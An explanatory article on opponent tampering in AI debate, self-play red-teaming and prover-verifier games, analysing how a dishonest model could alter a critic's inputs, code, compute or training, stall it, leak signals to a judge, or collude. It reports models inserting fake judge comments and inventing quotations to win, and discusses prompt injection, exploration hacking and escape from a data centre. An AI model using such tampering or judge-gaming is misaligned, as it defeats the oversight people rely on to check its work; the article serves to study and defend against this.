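# Opponent tampering in AI debate, self-play red-teaming and prover-verifier games

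## How opposing AI systems are used for oversight, and what counts as tampering

Adversarial oversight means checking or training an AI system by rewarding another AI system for exposing its errors. Researchers developed it for work that people cannot easily check, such as a long proof or a large program. It has taken three main forms. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, human or machine, who picks the winner. Self-play red-teaming trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other to make the defender more robust. In a prover-verifier game, a stronger model tries to convince a weaker one, which learns to accept only correct claims.

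Each scheme assumes that both sides can read the true evidence, run their own code and finish in time. Opponent tampering breaks that assumption by changing the other side's inputs, code, computing resources or learning in a way that the rules do not allow. Besides making the contest unfair, disabling the other side may leave the judge with no other way to notice the problem, because the judge relies on the contest to check answers that the judge cannot check alone.

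### Why a contest can help a judge who cannot check the answer

Suppose a model, the proposer, has written a 20,000-line program that reports the highest temperature a weather station recorded each month. The proposer claims that the program works. A second model, the critic, claims that it has a bug and reports zero when every reading in a month is below zero. The judge doesn't have time to read the program but can test the critic's claim by running the program on three readings, −8, −5 and −3. If the program printed −3, the critic would lose, but it prints 0, so the critic wins. Because the bug is real, the critic is the honest side, meaning the participant that argues for the true answer.

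The judge could settle the matter because a single failing input refutes the claim that a program works on every possible input. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based the scheme on the more general hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and left it to experiments to test whether this holds in any given setting. One of their examples is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play out the rest of the game, the novice can count the score.

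Another of their illustrations shows how debate can narrow a disagreement. One debater states how many prime numbers lie below about a million, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent picks the half. After about twenty halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more direct method, cross-examination, which fits the weather program well. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the opponent points to one faulty step, and the judge inspects only that step. For a logic circuit of a million gates, the judge needs to read about 23 bits of the record, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power.

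In the first experiment, which was very small, Irving and colleagues showed two players a handwritten digit and hid it from the judge, an image classifier. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen in debate. Its accuracy in debate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. The players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify any, and Irving and colleagues state that debate works only if the evidence it reveals cannot be a lie.

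Results with language models are more mixed. The closest match to the bug dispute is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in which weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic worked better than letting the proposer argue alone, and the judge's rate of endorsing wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. A critic could offer an input on which the code failed, and the judge could check it. The other two pairings, both on code, showed no gain. In those, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without verifying it.

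In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert model argue for one answer did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Debates like these fairly often produce wrong verdicts without any interference, so a wrong verdict does not prove tampering.

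### One round of each scheme

In the original form of debate, both models receive the question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain equals the other's loss.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on a shorter version of debate about mathematics problems. The model plays both generator and critic. The generator reasons in private and then writes a visible solution. The critic sees the question and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique. A weaker model, which is not trained, acts as judge. It reads all the visible text and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is right. If six votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and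 the critic receives 0.25. The rewards depend on the judge's votes, not on the true answer.

Self-play red-teaming, by contrast, aims to make one of the players more resistant to attack. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the attacker moves first. It receives a seed prompt, either a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it, and rewrites it to make a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed or the attacker's private reasoning. Automatic classifiers then label the prompt and the answer. The attacker gains if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request, and the defender gains in the opposite cases. Without the harmless seeds, a defender could win every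 round by refusing everything. For models that had already been through ordinary safety training, this game cut the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attacker achieves its goal, by up to 95%.

In a red-team version of the weather dispute, the attacker might add a comment to the program telling any reviewer to report that the program has no bugs. This is a prompt injection, text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The defender, acting as reviewer, earns its reward by ignoring the comment and finding the bug.

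A prover-verifier game has no judge apart from the verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game played on school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the verifier, a small model, first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using labelled solutions from earlier rounds. The prover, a larger model, then receives a problem and a role. It is rewarded most for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The verifier reads one solution at a time and sees no objections from a rival. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky solutions became subtler. People with limited time also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions and better at judging the helpful ones. In the weather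 dispute, a sneaky prover would write a program that looks right but mishandles months below zero.

### Four targets of tampering

**Inputs** are whatever the other side reads, including the question, the evidence and the transcript so far. Suppose the proposer replaces the critic's copy of the weather program with one in which the bug is repaired. The critic tests it on a month of below-zero temperatures, gets the correct answer of −3 and concedes. The judge then approves the original program, which still prints 0. The transcript looks normal because the critic truthfully reported its result.

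**Code** includes the other side's program, its tools and its weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. This time the critic has the right file, but its testing tool has been altered to report a pass whatever the program prints, so the verdict is again "no bug". A judge who reran the test on a separate machine would catch either trick, but only if the critic had mentioned the month below zero, which it has little reason to do after its test passes.

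Tampering with **compute** takes away the time, memory or running processes the critic needs to use its file and tools, without altering the file or tools themselves. The proposer might occupy so much of a shared machine that the critic's test does not finish before the deadline. The critic then submits nothing, and the judge has only the proposer's case. Under a forfeit rule, which gives the match to one side when the other crashes, times out or submits something invalid, the proposer would win because the test stalled. The judge can see that something is missing, but not whether the critic was obstructed, crashed through its own fault or had nothing to report.

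**Learning** means the data and updates that shape the other side, and interference with it can happen months before the dispute. The proposer slips programs with this exact mistake, labelled "correct", into the critic's training data. During the dispute, the critic has the true file, sound tools and plenty of time, but it never tries a month below zero. An inspection of the match would find nothing wrong, and the critic would miss the same mistake in later disputes.

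Tampering can also leave the verdict correct. If the program had been sound and the proposer had stalled the critic anyway, the judge would have been right to approve it, but the contest would have given the judge no reason to. So counting correct verdicts is a poor test for tampering, especially when most of the disputed programs work.

### When changing the other side's input is a legal move

Whether an act counts as tampering depends on the rules of the setup, so no list of forbidden acts can define it. In red-teaming, for example, writing the planted comment is the attacker's job. But in a debate whose rules give both sides the same fixed file, a proposer that slips the identical comment into the critic's copy has tampered with the critic's input, even though the comment may have the same effect on the reader.

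Red-teaming systems have to state such rules in detail. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) may alter one tool response or certain unprivileged files, and it earns no reward for an invalid attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), each training environment has its own threat model, which defines what an adversary can see, change and do.

An AI system can influence its opponent's learning without tampering. Kirchner and colleagues designed their game so that the verifier later trains on the sneaky prover's false solutions, with correct labels. This training improves the verifier. If the prover could change the labels, doing so would be tampering.

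Tampering requires changing something on the opponent's side, so reading alone does not count. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, because intentional lies would then be easy to discover. Training must treat those numbers as fixed, however, or it could teach one debater to adjust its own activations to steer the other's actions. Where the rules keep reasoning private, as in the systems of Liu and Kenton, a side that read its opponent's reasoning would be breaking the rules but not tampering.

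Rules also leave gaps. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every match because the judge favoured length, so they imposed word limits. Until then, the rules allowed a very long critique even if an opponent had to spend most of its time answering it. The weather dispute has a similar gap if its rules set a deadline but don't limit how much of a shared machine each side may use. A proposer that left the critic too little of the machine could then claim to have broken no rule, and the designers would have to decide what they had meant to allow.

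### False argument, judge hacking and collusion

A debater can win dishonestly without tampering with its opponent. The best-known case in debate theory is the obfuscated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently and the other cannot efficiently refute. For example, the proposer might defend the weather program with a proof of several hundred steps, one of them false, and the critic might be unable to find that step in the time it has. The critic still has its true inputs, its own code and all the computing power the rules promised, so separating the two models more strictly would not help. Different rules for how to argue might help, but they would not help a critic whose file has been swapped.

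A model can also win dishonestly by manipulating the judge. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when a model exploits a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. Kenton and colleagues saw a crude form of this when they trained their model against the judge without a critic. The model began inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. In a later experiment with a critic and a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. In both cases, the false text appeared in the model's own turn and acted on the judge's beliefs, so neither counts as opponent tampering. The critic would have tampered with its opponent if it had added the invented words to the stored solution before the generator reread it to write a rebuttal.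 In a prover-verifier game, the verifier is both judge and opponent, so whether the prover is tampering depends on how it influences the verifier. The sneaky prover is allowed to write a misleading solution but not to change the verifier's weights.

Collusion differs from tampering in that both sides gain. The critic might not report the below-zero bug because the proposer will overlook something else next week. A zero-sum reward is meant to remove this motive, since within a single match one side can gain only if the other loses. Irving and colleagues reject the idea of rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They also consider a debater that hacks the debate's code so that both sides win forever. That debater tampers with the score, and its opponent benefits. If the proposer instead changed the critic's reward to favor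 silence, the outcome would look like collusion, but it would have begun as tampering with the critic's learning.

Irving and colleagues argue that if a debater hacks the game's code or tries to manipulate the human judge, the other debater can win by pointing out the attempt. This defence works only if the other debater can detect the attempt and report it in time. It fails if that debater is working from a swapped file and sees nothing wrong, or if its processes have stalled and it cannot report what it sees.

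## Debate theory: what the guarantees assume about the honest debater

The theorems about debate are much stronger than the experimental results. Under stated conditions, they guarantee that an honest debater can beat any dishonest one, even one with unlimited computing power. However, the theorems define an opponent as something that can only send messages, so the guarantee does not cover an opponent that tampers.

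### The formal definition

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a debate as three programs, the debaters A and B and a judge V, which all receive the same question x. All three can also consult an oracle, a black box that stands for human judgement and other outside information such as search results. In round i, debater A sends the message

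aᵢ = A(x, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁)

and B's program computes its own message, bᵢ, from the same material. Everyone can read every message. After the last round, the judge runs V on the question and the full transcript, and outputs 1 to accept A's claim or 0 to reject it.

The guarantee requires an honest A to win with probability above one half when the claim is true, and an honest B to keep A's probability of winning below one half when it is false, whatever program the opponent runs. The honest debater must do this within a fixed number of steps, while the dishonest one has no limit. In the simplest protocols, which involve no randomness, the honest debater always wins.

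In this model, "whatever program" includes only programs that turn the question and the transcript into the next message. The dishonest debater can compute without limit, but it cannot interfere with the machines, for example by editing the other side's copy of x, pausing its processor or rewriting its weights.

The definition therefore takes several things for granted about the honest debater, and an opponent could tamper with each of them.

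| What the definition takes for granted | Target of tampering | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater reads the true question and transcript | Inputs | It gives a correct reply to the wrong dispute |
| Its message enters the transcript unchanged | Inputs | The judge reads something that the debater never sent |
| It runs the program that the theorem describes | Code | The theorem does not apply to whatever runs instead |
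| It has enough steps to finish | Compute | Its message comes late or not at all |
| Training has produced that program | Learning | A winning strategy exists, but the trained model does not play it |

Altering one of the honest debater's messages also tampers with its inputs, because each reply depends on all the earlier messages, including its own. Tampering with learning is a slightly different case, since the theorems prove only that a winning program exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect self-play training to find that program because the side with the correct answer gets more reward on average. That reasoning fails if the opponent can change the rewards or the training updates.

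A missing message matters most in deployment, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop the human judge to save effort. The system then accepts A's output unless B points out a flaw, so it would accept a wrong answer if A had stalled B.

### One altered message in a million-step dispute

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for long computations, an opponent would have to change very little. Suppose the proposer and the critic disagree about a run of the weather program on a century of records. The run takes 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, and the judge has no time to repeat it. The proposer claims that the program ends by printing −3, but it actually prints 0.

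The proposer first states what the program's memory held halfway through. Since the start of the run is right and the claimed end is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and the critic says which. The proposer then states the memory at the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge carries it out to see who is right.

The critic contributes only 20 answers, each "first" or "second". Suppose the proposer gives the true memory at the halfway point, so that the error lies in the second half, and the critic answers "second". If the transcript shows "first" instead, the dispute moves to the half with no error. The proposer can then tell the truth in every remaining round, and the judge will find nothing wrong at the last step. An honest proposer is similarly vulnerable, because if someone enters a false memory state in its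 name, a dishonest critic has a real error to pursue.

Suppose that each honest message has a 1% chance of being altered, independently of the others, and that one alteration loses the dispute. The honest side gets through all 20 rounds without an alteration with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so it loses about 18% of the disputes it should win. For a run of a billion steps, which takes 30 rounds, it loses 26%. Keeping these losses below 1% over 20 rounds would require the chance of alteration to be no more than about 0.05% per message.

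Deliberate tampering is harder to correct than random faults. The usual way to reduce chance errors in such protocols is to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. With random faults, three runs would cut the 18% to about 9%, and five runs would cut it to 4.5%. But an opponent that can alter messages at will does not depend on a 1% chance. It has to change only one answer out of 20, and it can do so in every repeat.

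The critic would also have no way to report that it did not write something, because its message in this protocol is a single bit that can only name one half of the run.

Cross-examination, in which one debater writes out the whole run and the other names one faulty step, is safer only if the chance of alteration applies to each message rather than each bit. The critic sends only one message, so a 1% chance per message would lose 1% of disputes. But naming one step in a million takes 20 bits, and any wrong bit sends the judge to a different step, so a 1% chance per bit brings the loss back to 18%. Those 20 bits are most of the 23 that the judge reads in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Debate is efficient with your time*, so an opponent that can change a few bits of the record can decide the verdict.

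### Can the other debater report the attack?

Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent to counter attacks on the system. They argue that if one debater, Alice, hacked the code so that the game stopped being zero-sum and both sides always won, the other debater, Bob, could win by exposing the attempt.

Bob has a reason to report Alice's hack only while the game is still zero-sum, because exposing her then wins him the match. Once the hack makes both sides win whatever happens, he gains nothing by reporting it, so he has to report it before it succeeds. Irving and colleagues see part of this problem in the related case of a debater that learns to manipulate the human judge. They expect that people might notice early successes, for example because whoever moves first starts to win every time, but they add that this would not help if the very first success set a misaligned system free.

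Opponent tampering leaves the game zero-sum, so Bob still has an incentive to report Alice, but the tampering may prevent him from doing so. Even if he notices the attack and has time to describe it, Alice might edit the description before the judge reads it.

Even when a report of tampering reaches the judge, the judge must be able to check it, because any losing debater could claim that someone had changed its file. In the weather dispute, the judge could compare the critic's file with the original if somebody had kept a copy out of both debaters' reach. Without that copy, believing such complaints would give dishonest debaters an easy way to win, and ignoring them would let tampering go unpunished.

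Irving and colleagues are uneasy about their own reply. A debate system might be safe because the agents stay honest throughout training, or because the debate corrects any agent that suddenly turns dishonest. If it is safe only because the agents stay honest, they write, it is probably not stable under large disturbances. Tampering makes this worse because the correction has to come from the opponent, which the dishonest agent would disable.

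### Reading an opponent's state and writing to it

Irving and colleagues propose letting debaters read each other's activations, which would in effect make a single agent argue against itself. Their proposal includes a safeguard that depends on how training works.

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change to each weight would have changed the result, and then adjusts the weights. If Bob's reply depends on Alice's activations, Alice's weights can affect the result through both Alice's statements and the activations Bob reads. Training through the activations would push Alice towards internal states that make Bob reply badly, regardless of what Alice said. Irving and colleagues prevent this by letting Bob read the activations but treating them as constants when calculating Alice's update.

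This safeguard might not be enough for models that reason in writing before they answer. Reinforcement learning can reward that reasoning as part of the model's output, so if the opponent could read it, training could favour text that misleads the opponent, even if no gradients pass between the two models.

Read access alone gives Bob, the honest debater, extra information about Alice, but it doesn't change Bob's program, which still has the true question. If Alice could write to Bob's activations, Bob's computation would change partway through, and a proof about Bob's original program would no longer apply.

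In one protocol, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dishonest debater could break the guarantee just by reading the honest debater's random number, even though reading it would not count as tampering. When the disputed computation involves chance, the debaters generate random numbers together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. The result is fair if at least one of the numbers is random and the other does not depend on it. A dishonest debater that saw the honest number first could choose its own to get whatever outcome it wanted. All the probabilities it reported would still be accurate, so the honest debater would find nothing to object to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by taking the numbers from copies of the debaters that cannot communicate. The computer-checked version of their proof uses an outside source of randomness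 instead.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced the questioning of copies in *Writeup* for another reason. In their debates between people about physics puzzles, dishonest debaters kept avoiding refutation by using vague language. In one debate, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The claim that displacement increases is true only of the ice, but the water would spill only if it were true of both together. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack.

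The cross-examination rules let an opponent pick an earlier statement and question a copy of the debater as it was when it wrote that statement. The copy has no access to the later attack, so it cannot fit its answer to it. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The opponent can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show.

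Barnes and colleagues could only imitate this with human debaters. One untested plan was to have a second member of each team leave the room and later answer knowing only the earlier part of the debate. A language model is easier to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running several copies or, with less computation, asking the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context.

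Either method works only if the copy is intact. If a dishonest debater could tell its earlier copies about the later attack, they would all give the answer that helps it, and the honest debater would unknowingly collect false evidence. Interfering with the honest debater's copies would do even more harm. Barnes and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies, and to rule against a debater when there is compelling evidence that it has lied. A single altered answer from an honest debater's copy would look like that evidence.

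The judge also has to trust the record of earlier passages. Debaters can save space by referring to a passage by number, and under the rules, the judge must assume that the system reproduces it correctly. If a debater could edit the stored passage, it could change what its opponent appeared to have said.

The theoretical argument for cross-examination also assumes that the two debaters are copies of one model, so the honest debater has the same knowledge as its opponent and can predict which questions will expose it. An opponent that tampered with the honest debater's weights or training would destroy that advantage, possibly without causing any errors that an ordinary test would detect.

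### What the UK safety case sketch assumes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe for the UK AI Security Institute what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, an AI company uses an AI agent for research. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate both before and during deployment.

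Under this argument, a few errors are tolerable because sabotaging the research would take some minimum number of bad actions. Debate training keeps the agent's error rate below a small bound, so the agent cannot fit that many bad actions into one session, and the resets stop them from adding up across sessions.

Buhl and colleagues argue that the setting can tolerate errors "assuming sufficient security in the environment implementation". They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that developers may need evidence that it will not tamper with the deployment, for example by switching off the continued training. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, because they assume the system is not extremely superhuman.

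The sketch lists three ways the agent could cause unacceptable harm: false research, malicious code and escape from the data centre. It leaves out sabotage of the opposing debater, which would damage the argument at an earlier stage because the bound on errors comes from debate. During a session, the agent is allowed to use the data centre's resources however it likes. If the critic ran on the same machines, the agent might be able to stall or alter it without leaving the data centre. Continued training would then reward the agent for errors that a working critic would have caught.

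Buhl and colleagues add a stricter check on the finished paper. A version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If one debate wrongly passes a bad paper 10% of the time, three independent debates would all pass it 0.1% of the time. But if the same altered critic takes part in all three, the debates are likely to fail together, so repeating them adds little.

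Buhl and colleagues did not intend their 2025 sketch as proof that a real system is safe. They wrote that current techniques could not support a strong argument of this kind. They worried most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them.

### What later protocols change

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) reduces the computing power that an honest debater needs. The original theory gave both debaters unlimited power, and defending a true claim could take an exponential number of steps. In the newer protocols, the honest debater needs to do only a little more work than the disputed computation takes. For the million-step run, that is on the order of 20 million basic operations, however much power the opponent has. Lowering this requirement helps somewhat against tampering with compute, because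 it is harder to leave the honest debater with too little. But the theorem only establishes how many steps the honest debater needs. The people running the debate still have to make sure it gets them, whether the threat is a direct attack or an opponent that uses up the debater's compute with demands the rules allow.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments. One example concerns a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but cannot tell which one to attack.

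In this protocol, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities and must say whether it is too high or too low. If nobody can locate the flaw, the prover cannot reliably tell which, so it earns little reward.

The protocol restricts honest provers to stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. A finding that two thirds of studies support a drug is fairly stable, because serious flaws in up to a sixth of the studies would not overturn the majority. A mathematical proof that fails if any one step is false may not be stable. In a July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability, which had caused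 an error in the main theorem.

None of this protects the estimator from tampering, and in some ways the protocol makes the estimator more dependent on its surroundings. The guarantee allows an honest estimator to have more computing power than the prover and to query the prover's program throughout its calculation. The proof constructs the estimator only after fixing the prover's strategy, so it would not cover a prover that changed afterwards. The random draws have to come from a trusted source. In the last round, the protocol runs the prover with no other debate context, which requires a clean copy of the prover, as cross-examination does.

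The estimator's probabilities must also stay unaltered, because the prover's reward depends on the errors in them. Suppose the estimator assigns a probability of 0.9 to claims that are true nine times out of ten. In the last round, a prover that calls this too low gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, an average of zero. If the prover can change the recorded figure to 0.3 and still calls it too low, it gains 0.7 when the claim is true and loses 0.3 when it is false, an average gain of 0.6.

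That is far more than the theorem guarantees an honest prover, which is an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Here d is the number of levels in the argument, and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. In the drug example, ρ is 4, so with three levels the guaranteed reward is 1/256, or about 0.004. A dishonest prover that altered the final estimate in one debate out of a hundred could average 0.006. Training meant to teach honesty could then teach tampering instead, even if tampering rarely succeeded.

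Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that breaks no rules and wins with a correct claim, but uses its choice of arguments to convey something else. In their example, a debater shows that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. In the mathematical version, which uses the protocol for computations that involve chance, the debater shifts every probability it reports up or down depending on a hidden fact, by too little for an honest cross-examiner to object. The information leaked into the judge's record grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift.

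The leak may be very slow. For the least sensitive computations that their theorem covers, the debater's chances of winning are guaranteed to stay almost unchanged only if the shift is below 1/2,400. Ignoring constant factors, their formula implies that a signal that weak would take several million rounds to become clear.

This failure can occur even when both debaters have their true inputs, their own code and all the time they need, so separating them more strictly would not prevent it. The paper also keeps the older assumptions, since its protocol still relies on independent copies of the debaters. Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner object when the reported probabilities drift in one direction over many rounds. A check over 100 rounds can detect a shift one-tenth the size of the smallest shift detectable in a single round. This check would not help if the opponent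 had stalled the cross-examiner or altered the samples the cross-examiner uses to estimate the true probabilities.

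## Refereed computation: exhausting the honest side's time and computing power

Debate theory establishes how many steps an honest debater needs, but not how the debater can complete them when its opponent tries to slow it down. Researchers have studied that problem more closely in the neighbouring field of refereed computation. There, a referee with little computing power settles a disagreement between two or more parties about the result of a long computation, assuming that at least one of them is honest. Blockchain companies now settle disputes over large sums this way, so they have had to plan for opponents who delay, flood or outspend an honest party.

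### From corrupted messages to rented servers

The field started from a tampering problem. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1988) describes a verifier with limited computing power that consults an all-powerful oracle over lines on which someone maliciously corrupts messages. It requires only that some of the oracle's messages arrive intact. A verifier that can't tell true messages from corrupted ones is in much the same position as a judge who hears one honest and one dishonest party. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) credits the 1988 paper with introducing refereed games, in which two provers argue for opposite answers. It also cites a 1997 result by Feige and Kilian that, with one round of questions, the referee can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially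 long. With many rounds, the referee can settle any problem solvable in exponential time. The provers in these results have unlimited computing power, which real machines lack.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) replaced the unlimited provers with ordinary servers. A client sends the same program to several servers and gets the correct answer if at least one is honest. When two servers disagree, the client uses the halving procedure from debate to find the first step on which they differ. The client relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A server can commit to everything in its memory by sending one hash, and later prove what any single memory cell held by sending a few more. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*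 (2013), describes a prototype that did this for Windows programs on live cloud servers.

The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the computation's length and memory. For ten billion steps and a billion memory cells, it needs about 34 halvings to find the disputed step, then about 30 hashes for each memory cell that step touches. The referee can verify the exact output of any deterministic program this way, but it can't tell whether that was the right program to run.

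### Disputes with money at stake

A blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many computers that each repeat every computation, which makes computing on it slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup moves most of this work off the chain. Someone runs the transactions elsewhere and posts the result with a deposit, and the chain accepts the result unless somebody objects in time, usually within about a week. If somebody does object, a program on the chain acts as referee. An attacker whose false result went unchallenged could take other people's money. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value held in the three leading rollups on the Ethereum blockchain at over $30 billion in February 2025.

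The attacker doesn't have to win an argument if it can keep the honest party silent until the deadline, and the same is true in a debate system that accepts any answer the critic doesn't challenge. In *BoLD*, a dispute protocol for the Arbitrum rollup, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) plan for an attacker that holds back the honest party's messages, puts its own messages first, drags the dispute out or uses up the honest party's resources. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), who describe a rival protocol called *Dave*, identify those resources as transaction fees, computing power and deposits.

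Holding back an honest party's messages is opponent tampering, but flooding the referee with false claims usually isn't, since anyone may file a claim. The protocols have to withstand both, because either can make an honest party miss its deadline and lose.

In each round of Alvarez and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the honest party's moves before deciding which moves the chain will carry out and in what order. It can also suspend honest moves for up to a fixed total time, which the designers conservatively set at about a week. But it can't alter a move or block one forever.

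### A tournament between claims

Anyone may file a claim, so one attacker can file many under different names, which is called a Sybil attack. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed two ways to handle many opponents. The honest party could argue against all of them at once, which might exhaust its computing power, or the referee could eliminate dishonest parties over successive rounds, which might take as many rounds as there are false claims.

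*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains why a simple knockout fails, even though it would make false claims eliminate one another. A dishonest party can state the correct final result, enter a match as its defender and lose on purpose by lying about the middle of the computation. The referee could instead put everyone who agrees on the result into one team, but the dishonest members could still contradict the honest ones about the intermediate steps.

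Nehab and Teixeira solve this by making each party commit to the whole history of the run. The party hashes the machine's state after every step, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the computation hash.

1. Each party sends its computation hash, with a proof that its run begins from the agreed starting state.
2. The referee puts parties with the same hash into one team and pairs the teams off.
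3. In each match, the referee asks both teams for the two hashes that make up their computation hash, one for each half of the run. Any member may answer. The referee checks that the two hashes do combine into the one above them.
4. If the teams differ on the first half, the referee continues with that half, and otherwise with the second. It repeats this until it reaches the first step on which they disagree.
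5. One team supplies a record of what that step read from memory and wrote to it. The referee carries out the step itself. If the record supports the team's claim, the referee eliminates the other team. It also eliminates any team that misses a deadline.
6. The winners meet in the next round, until one team is left.

This design removes one weakness of halving in debate, where a single altered answer could redirect the dispute. The tournament's referee works out which half to examine by comparing hashes, and it would reject an altered hash. Once the true computation hash is on record, changing the honest team's messages can use up its time but can't make it appear to give a false answer.

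### One honest party against 1,000 false claims

Suppose one honest party faces 1,000 different false claims, and each match takes eight minutes. Playing the matches one after another would take 8,000 minutes, or about five and a half days. Playing them all at once would take eight minutes but need 1,000 times the computing power.

In a knockout, each round removes about half the claims, so it takes ten rounds, or 80 minutes, to reduce 1,001 claims to one. There are still 1,000 matches, because each match removes one claim, but the honest party takes part in at most ten of them. The other 990 or more are between false claims.

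Doubling the number of false claims to 2,000 makes the honest party play only one more match. This is the "exponential advantage" that Nehab and Teixeira claim for the honest party. If each match cost $10, an attacker would have to file about a million claims to make the honest party spend $200.

They tested the protocol with one honest program and 300 dishonest ones, on a calculation of household electricity bills that took more than ten billion instructions. Committing to the history raised the running time from 109 to 250 seconds on one processor core. The honest program won, and the nine rounds took 128 minutes. All 301 programs ran on a single computer and the dishonest ones falsified only their own runs, so the test covered false claims but not interference.

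A match also takes eight minutes only if everyone answers promptly. If either side can stretch a match to a week, 1,000 matches in sequence could take 19 years. The knockout could take ten weeks, which is still a long time to freeze people's money.

### How BoLD limits delay, and what that costs

The protocol that Arbitrum used from 2020 had a serious problem with delay because it let each party fight only one match at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attack in which one of the attacker's accounts backs a false result and the others pose as honest parties by backing the correct one. The posing accounts challenge the false result one at a time and lose each match as slowly as possible, while the real honest parties wait their turn. With ten accounts, an attacker could delay the result for about 20 week-long challenge periods, at the cost of ten deposits. Arbitrum therefore let only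 a short list of approved parties take part.

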